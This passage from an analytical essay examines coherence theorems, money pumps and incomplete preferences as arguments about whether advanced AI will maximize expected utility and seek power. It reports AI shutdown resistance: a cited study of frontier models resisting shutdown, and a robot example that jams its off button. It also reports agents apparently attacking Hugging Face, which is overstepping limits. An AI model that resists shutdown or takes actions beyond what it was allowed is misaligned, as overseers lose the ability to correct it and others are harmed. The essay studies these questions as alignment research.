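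Wentworth and Lorell consider the lack of uncertainty the most important limitation. They expect the result to hold under small departures from optimality, but the proof fails if the agent can't observe the whole state. They would also like to derive the agent's probabilities, as Savage did, but this theorem doesn't include any.

### Several utility functions instead of one

If we give up completeness and keep the other axioms, we can still prove a weaker theorem. The economist Robert Aumann studied utility without completeness in 1962. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok later showed, in a paper published in 2004, that if preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set $U$ of utility functions such that

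$$X \succsim Y \iff EU_u(X) \ge EU_u(Y) \ \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

An agent has a preferential gap when the functions rank two options differently, as the woman's rankings do with the egg and the album. If the set contains only one function, the model reduces to expected utility maximization.

A commenter on Thornley's essay had similarly conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences might behave as if it rolled a die before each game to pick a utility function, then followed that function throughout. Thornley thought this roughly matched a published theorem. But the theorem describes only the agent's preferences, not how it chooses when they don't settle the matter, so the die is an addition. An agent that rolled the die again before every trade could exchange the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone.

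Another commenter suggested combining a set of utility functions with Thornley's policy, and thought the result might count as a coherence theorem if expected utility were interpreted more broadly. The representation theorem meets only the broad definition of a coherence theorem. It takes transitivity, independence and continuity as axioms, so it doesn't show that an agent that violates them loses anything.

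### Are the conclusions of money-pump arguments theorems?

Thornley denies that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions. But we can move those assumptions into the "if" part of a theorem. For Chang's pump, this gives:

Suppose an agent prefers A to A−, has a preferential gap between B and each of them, and at every step may choose any option unless it prefers another that is still available. Then some sequence of offers can leave it with A− when it could have kept A.

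The proof is the pair of exchanges described above. The result is a very simple theorem, and it meets the penalty definition. Gustafsson's argument would also become a theorem if we stated his principles of rationality as conditions.

Chang's pump still doesn't meet the narrow definition, because the theorem assumes something about how the agent chooses as well as what it prefers. We can't drop that assumption. The shorter proof of Thornley's point also establishes a theorem, which is that an agent with the same gaps in its preferences can avoid dominated outcomes if it knows the offers and keeps to a plan. So Thornley is right that the narrow claim doesn't follow, but this is because its "if" part assumes too little, whether we call the pump an argument or a theorem.

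Each theorem holds for the agents it describes. We could find out which one applies to a particular machine by offering it the same final choice after it has turned down different options, and seeing whether its answer changes.

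## What each definition implies for arguments about AI agency

Nobody can offer test trades to an AI that doesn't exist yet, so people have tried to use coherence theorems to predict how advanced systems will behave. In the essay he wrote as EJT, Thornley sets out their *coherence argument* in three steps:

1. There are theorems which state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
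2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI as maximizing expected utility.

Many writers then add that such an AI will probably look goal-directed, acquire power and resources, and resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals.

The argument has a gap even if the theorems exist. An AI can be "liable" to pursue dominated strategies without ever doing so, so the second step must be that advanced AI would avoid them in every situation it could possibly face. It is understandable that training would remove losses that happen during training, but less clear why it would remove losses that never happen.

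### The argument under each definition

On the narrow definition, the argument starts from a theorem that may not exist. About a year after his essay, Thornley wrote that nobody had disputed his claim that there is no such theorem. This is slightly exaggerated, since one critic had tried unsuccessfully to build the theorem from money pumps and the complete-class theorem.

Under the penalty definition, we can start from a real theorem, such as Wald's. But we also have to assume that the AI assigns a number to each outcome in each state of the world, that it averages those numbers when it knows the odds, and that no available policy dominates its policy as a whole. Starting from a Dutch book theorem requires even more assumptions, because coherent betting odds don't constrain the AI's preferences among outcomes.

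According to Thornley, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agrees with him about what the complete-class theorem implies, but considers omitting the condition that preferences are complete and transitive a benign mistake. Thornley replies that completeness and transitivity are a major part of what the coherence argument is supposed to establish. Shah's view makes sense for someone who already expects any capable agent to have complete preferences. One of Thornley's critics did expect this, and challenged him to describe a powerful and economically useful system without complete preferences.

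On the broad definition, an argument about AI agency can combine the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with the premise that advanced AI will satisfy all four axioms. But the theorem shows that satisfying the axioms is equivalent to being representable as an expected utility maximizer, so the premise only restates the conclusion. The theorem can still help someone who doubts the conclusion, because it shows that if the conclusion is false, advanced AI must violate at least one of the axioms.

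### What the authors meant to predict

People in this debate often answer a claim that their opponents didn't make. At least three claims are in play:

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| We will be able to represent every sufficiently advanced AI as maximizing expected utility. | One advanced AI that we can't represent this way |
| For every agent that we can't represent this way, some situation would lead it to a dominated strategy. | One such agent that avoids dominated strategies in every situation |
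| AI systems face some pressure to become more coherent. | Evidence that incoherence costs nothing, or that nothing responds to the cost |

Issawiki's *Coherence and goal-directed agency discussion* lists the point Yudkowsky was trying to make as its first disputed topic. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) quotes Yudkowsky's own summary. Yudkowsky expects strong optimization to remove violations of coherence that are "so easily computed as to be humanly predictable", so that, other things being equal, we won't be able to predict any violation. This is weaker than the first claim in the table, because an AI could still have violations that no human can find. But Yudkowsky's remark that non-maximizers must be "visibly shooting" themselves in the foot is at least as strong as the second claim.

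AI Impacts makes the second and third claims but explicitly denies that the first follows from them. The pressure towards coherence it describes may be so weak that it is often irrelevant. Wentworth's summary is that any system that doesn't act like a maximizer throws away resources. This goes further than the second claim because it describes actual waste.

Thornley attacks the second claim to remove the support for the first. He allows that AI trained in a standard way might maximize expected utility for some other reason, and that AI could be dangerous without maximizing it.

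### Any behavior maximizes something

In 2018 Shah argued that we couldn't infer goal-directed behavior from expected utility maximization even if the coherence argument worked. Consider a robot that lies on the ground and twitches. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the robot's next action, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot would in fact do } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

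The robot gets 1 at every step, the maximum possible, so it maximizes this function. We can construct such a function for any other behavior. If every possible agent maximizes some utility function, then we can't infer whether an AI is dangerous from the fact that it maximizes one.

A commenter noticed that the construction needs a small repair if the robot can stop running. Suppose its behavior leads it to switch itself off after three steps, for a total of 3. By doing something else at the third step, it could miss out on 1 but run for seven more steps and total 9. The repair gives it 0 at every step from its first deviation onward. Deviating at the third step then leaves it with 2, so its actual behavior is optimal again.

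Shah also considered the argument in a world without chance. Most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are about lotteries, so an AI that could foresee everything would only have to rank outcomes consistently. It would be odd to be able to deduce a threat to humanity from that. He sees the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Ten outcomes give 45 pairs to choose between, but if the choices are transitive, a ranked list of ten items describes them all. Adding lotteries makes the number of choices infinite, and ten numbers are still enough to describe them, though those numbers can be anything.

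Shah thought people were likely to build goal-directed AI, but he argued that the reasons for expecting this have to come from facts about people and how they build machines. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior.

The objection also complicates the dispute about preferential gaps. If an agent is "representable" whenever some utility function over whole histories fits its behavior, then every agent is representable, including the woman with the egg and the album, and we don't need a theorem to show it. Thornley's claim that we can't represent her is about her preferences. So the coherence argument's conclusion is either trivial or about preferences, which we can't infer directly from behavior.

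### Resources that an agent doesn't waste

Wentworth thought it "wildly misleading" to say that all behavior maximizes expected utility. In his view, coherence theorems implicitly assume that the agent wants more resources, either for their own sake or to exchange for something else. We learn what else it wants from what it spends them on. If it could have reached the same result while spending less in every possible world, it has wasted resources, and we can't explain the waste away by saying that the agent wanted it.

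Suppose a delivery robot drives in a circle and returns to where it started with less charge. If we assume that it cares only about its location and its charge, the trip was a mistake. Wentworth applies the same idea to *E. coli*, a bacterium that has to use limited energy efficiently as it swims in search of food. He expects coherence theorems to yield predictions about the bacterium that experiments could refute.

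Shah replied that this supported his point, because one has to assume that there is a resource and that the agent doesn't care how it gets used. He agreed that such assumptions are often easy and obvious for a particular system, and that the theorems then have content. But someone who knows only that a future AI will be intelligent has no basis for these assumptions. Wentworth called this a fair answer and thought they were basically aligned, though he still believed that many readers had learned from Shah to underestimate how often coherence arguments apply to real systems.

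Wentworth admits that the theorems themselves don't show that resources exist. He expects them to exist because of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals give an agent reason to acquire the same things, such as money or energy. He thinks this is a strong reason, at least for agents that have a significant impact on the world. A biologist studying bacteria can use this reason, but someone who wants to use coherence theorems to *prove* that AI will seek resources can't rely on it without arguing in a circle.

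He also describes a counterexample to his own summary of the theorems. An idealized financial market doesn't waste resources, yet in general no single utility function describes it. He blames an assumption that the system has no relevant internal state. The distribution of wealth among a market's traders is such a state, and it changes as they trade. He suspects that a better theorem would show that an efficient system is equivalent to a market of expected utility maximizers.

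### States, histories and ice cream

Ngo mostly agreed with Shah but thought the issue was more complicated. He considered a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller's preferences are about whole histories, they may simply like round trips, and no series of choices could show that they are incoherent.

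If the traveller's preferences are about the state of the world at each moment, they seem to have spent 150 dollars to end up where they started. But this reading excludes some reasonable goals. You might want to write a book that somebody reads every year for the next thousand years. You can't tell from the state of the world at any one moment whether you have succeeded, because records of earlier readers might be lost or false. The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, because they are older and remember the trip.

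To call the traveller incoherent, we have to decide that a sunburn and some memories don't count as a difference, and no theorem tells us this. Ngo thought it would be better to give up formal coherence as a way to predict behavior and to talk about goal-directedness instead, which is at least openly subjective. (He later added that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad thrust.)

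Thornley describes an agent that pays to trade ice cream flavors in a circle. This example raises the same problem, because whether we should expect the agent to stop depends on what its preferences are about.

One reply is that considering only preferences about a single moment is needlessly narrow. An agent could care about several future moments, or about a long period, and coherence arguments would still apply to it. They would begin to fail only if the agent's preferences about its immediate actions outweighed everything it wanted for the future. This reply covers the book example, since an author who wants a thousand years of readers still has reason not to waste time and money while pursuing that goal.

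### From expected utility to power

An agent that only twitches can still be maximizing *some* utility function, so an argument that AI will seek power needs an assumption about which function the AI maximizes. Issawiki describes this as adding some condition X to "EU maximizer". Its candidates for X include having a simple or typical reward function, being able to turn extra resources into extra utility, and not having been specifically optimized away from goal-directedness.

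Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved a theorem using the condition about resources. If an agent can reach a higher utility only by using some additional resources, every optimal strategy uses them. In their example, the agent doesn't care what happens in the region of a toy universe where humans live, so it burns whatever is useful there to improve the other regions. The theorem doesn't apply to the twitching robot, which has no use for more resources.

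The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues instead assume a typical reward function. Suppose an AI can shut down now, or stay on and then choose among three other final outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favorite, shutting down is best for only one reward function in four, so most such agents will stay on. The twitching robot is an exception to this result too, but only because its reward function is unusual.

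*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes three objections to the argument that Turner and colleagues build on their theorems. First, Turner and colleagues argue only that AI would avoid shutdown, which is a weaker claim than that it would pursue its goals to the point of catastrophe. Second, feasible technical solutions might remove the danger. Third, knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values doesn't tell us much about what it will do with the values it has. In the example, if a designer deliberately makes shutdown the AI's favorite outcome, the other three reward functions pose no danger. Turner had already conceded, in a discussion of Shah's essay, that designers don't draw reward functions at random, but he thought this mattered little because we can still learn a lot from his results about the pressures that optimization creates.

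In 2026, a commenter on Shah's essay revived the argument by claiming that training supplies whatever the mathematics leaves out. The commenter reasoned that because reinforcement learning rewards a system for its results, it will eliminate strategies that go in circles, along with any strange preference for histories that contain circles. As evidence, the commenter cited that July's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI concluded its own agents had probably carried out. The commenter thought a system whose choices were too incoherent could never have managed the attack.

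Someone replied that this was a perfectly good argument, but that it supported the separate premise that the AI cares about outcomes. The premise has to be stated because one can describe a highly competent agent that doesn't care about outcomes, such as one that wants only to act at random and never plan. This person strongly expected powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem rules out the alternatives, and they thought this left an important opportunity for people trying to make AI safe. The two largely agreed about what to expect from training, but disagreed about whether the premise needs to be stated.

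### A pressure instead of a proof

Grace replied to Shah that coherence could make some behavior more likely even if it rules none out. She suggested three ways this might happen: an agent may notice its own incoherent preferences and correct them, whoever builds or selects the agent may favor coherence, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

In her example, a software assistant negotiates a gym membership for its user. It offers 5 dollars a week, accepts an upgrade to 7 dollars that adds morning classes, and then takes a 1 dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars and can't attend the morning classes. An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence, or that it just enjoys agreeing to things. But if it is actually driven by preferences for a better membership and for saving money, and weighs them differently in each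 comparison, then it has a reason by its own standards to change, whether or not an observer can find other preferences that would justify its choices.

So Grace has to treat preferences as something inside the agent. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple in it. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but we should expect the second to drive off once the couple decides where to go.

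AI Impacts lists the conditions for an incoherent agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the problem, the realistic chance of a loss must be large enough to be worth its attention, the loss must motivate it to become coherent, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. Grace points out that the pressure has evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

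Grace also expects reform to make agents more goal-directed. If a creature doesn't care whether it buys a red ball when the price is anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls, she thinks it will probably end up valuing a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones, and is much less likely to develop a passion for some particular sequence of purchases. Grace calls the creature's initial attitude indifference, but in Thornley's terms it is a preferential gap, because changing the price by one ball makes no difference to the creature. Her prediction therefore assumes that coherence pressures close gaps, which Thornley disputes. If a simple rule about past choices protects the creature from losses, the gap may not do enough harm to be worth fixing. In the LessWrong discussion of Grace's argument, one commenter made the general point that an agent might prefer an easy hack against a particular money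 pump to a difficult reform of all its preferences.

In the same discussion, Shah accepted much of what Grace said. He agreed that an agent that weakly has goals may come under pressure to have them more strongly, but he doubted the earlier inference that anything intelligent must have goals at all. For instance, he questioned whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything. Grace said that if this was his view, they agreed.

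Ngo objected that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to have the internal preferences that Grace describes. He compared expected utility to the health points of a video game character. One could prove theorems about health points, which clearly relate to health, but a person has no such number. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a proof that doctors should sort emergency patients by a number like that would be a great advance, even without a definition of "damage". Ngo agreed that such a number might help to sort patients but said it would be a bad guide to designing an artificial liver. He thinks people who use utility functions to reason about AI design are making the same kind of mistake.

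### Incomplete preferences and the off switch

The dispute matters to Thornley because he wants to build agents that violate completeness on purpose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the problem he wants to solve, which is how to build an AI that we can safely turn off, that tries neither to block its shutdown mechanism nor to trigger it, and that pursues its objectives effectively in the meantime. The problem has already appeared in a mild form. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on testing for it, cites a study by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish in which unfinished tasks led some frontier language models to resist shutdown.

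In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proved that the three requirements are hard to combine. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists his assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, that it prefers higher chances of better things, and that it plans by reasoning backwards from the end. Such an agent decides whether to interfere with the shutdown button or leave it alone by which of the resulting lotteries it prefers. It prevents shutdown if it expects to achieve more by staying on, and causes shutdown if it expects to do better by being off.

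An agent with no preference about when it shuts down would have no reason to interfere with its shutdown. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Suppose a workshop robot with such preferences will shut down on either Monday or Tuesday evening. For either shutdown day, it prefers making more widgets to making fewer. But it has no preference between making 5 widgets before a Monday shutdown and making 20 before a Tuesday shutdown.

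This lack of preference can't be indifference. If the robot were indifferent between 5 widgets with a Monday shutdown and 20 with a Tuesday shutdown, and also between those 5 widgets and 21 with a Tuesday shutdown, then by transitivity it would be indifferent between 20 and 21 widgets with a Tuesday shutdown. It would then have no reason to work. A robot with complete and transitive preferences therefore can't be both useful and neutral about when it shuts down, while a robot with preferential gaps can.

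Suppose the robot can spend one widget's worth of material to jam its shutdown button, which makes a Monday shutdown less likely:

| | Chance of Monday shutdown | Widgets if Monday | Widgets if Tuesday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 90% | 5 | 20 | 6.5 |
| Jam the button | 10% | 4 | 19 | 17.5 |

A robot that maximizes the expected number of widgets will jam the shutdown button. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proves that an agent that satisfies POST and some further conditions maximizes expected utility while ignoring the probability of each trajectory length. A robot like this leaves the button alone, because doing so gives it 5 widgets rather than 4 at one length and 20 rather than 19 at the other. It loses nothing by its own standards, although its owner gets 11 fewer widgets on average than if it had jammed the button.

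The protection works only if jamming the button reduces the number of widgets the robot can make by a given day. If jamming also gave the robot better materials, so that it made 6 widgets by Monday or 21 by Tuesday, a robot following the same rule would jam the button.

Thornley and four coauthors tested the training method in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They placed simple agents in small grid worlds where the agents could collect coins and press a button that delayed shutdown. The reward for an episode shrank if the agent kept choosing the same episode length. Under this reward, the agents learned to vary the length at random and to collect coins efficiently within each length. This shows that training can produce the pattern in simple agents, but the systems that worry people are far more complex.

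The proposal directly answers the critic who asked for a useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley suspects that safety researchers had overlooked the idea because they accepted coherence arguments and so considered such agents unworkable. If the narrow theorem were true, the workshop robot would be liable to pursue dominated strategies, and we might expect a more capable version to modify itself and start jamming buttons.

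The robot could also lose its neutrality about shutdown if Wentworth and Lorell are right that agents have a reason to fill the gaps in their preferences. Grace's other routes also matter. For example, a company that wants widgets has an obvious motive to replace a robot that averages 6.5 widgets with one that averages 17.5.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* instead describes a robot that tries to satisfy a human's preferences and learns about them from the human's messages. Every act includes an instruction to shut down or not. One requirement is that preferences about shutdown and preferences about the rest of the act don't depend on each other. Non-Archimedean utilities violate continuity, as when an agent puts avoiding death ahead of any amount of money. So safety researchers have considered deliberately giving up both of the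 axioms that Omohundro ignored, completeness and continuity.

### Capable agents and selection

Some theorems link an agent's success to a property other than expected utility maximization. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that we can extract this model from the agent's choices.

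The main idea resembles Savage's method for measuring beliefs. Suppose a robot will push a sticky door 100 times, and we let it choose between the goal that the door opens at most $k$ times and the goal that it opens more than $k$ times. A perfect agent picks whichever is more likely. If it switches from the second goal to the first when $k$ reaches 70, the median number of openings is 70, so the probability that the door opens on each push is within 0.01 of 0.7. We learn this from the robot's choices, without looking inside it or trying the door.

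An agent without such a model must fail at some of the goals more often than a capable agent would. The theorem therefore meets the penalty definition, with failure as the penalty and a world model as the property. It doesn't require the agent to have preferences of its own, since we supply the goals. It also gives no reason to expect complete preferences, since the workshop robot needs to know how widgets get made as much as any other robot does.

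Wentworth's idea of *selection theorems* addresses why a real system would satisfy a theorem's assumptions. A selection theorem would show what kinds of agents tend to emerge from a process such as evolution, training or competition for profit across a broad range of environments.

Wentworth mentions stock options as a case where we can already infer probabilities from behavior. Suppose a share will be worth 90, 100 or 110 dollars next month, and ignore interest. An option to buy it at 100 pays 10 dollars if the price is 110 and is otherwise worthless, so if the option costs 3 dollars, the implied probability of 110 is 0.3. An option to buy at 90 pays 10 dollars if the price is 100 and 20 if it is 110. If it costs 11 dollars, the probability of 100 must be 0.5, which leaves 0.2 for 90. A commenter explained that we can take these numbers seriously because traders profit by correcting wrong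 prices, and those who kept getting prices wrong have already lost much of their money.

A selection theorem for AI would treat training formally, as the commenter treated markets informally, and so would show how strong Grace's pressure is and which properties it favors. But markets penalize only the mistakes that traders get a chance to exploit. Similarly, we would learn more from a selection theorem about the situations an AI has met in training than about the rare ones that the narrow definition also covers.
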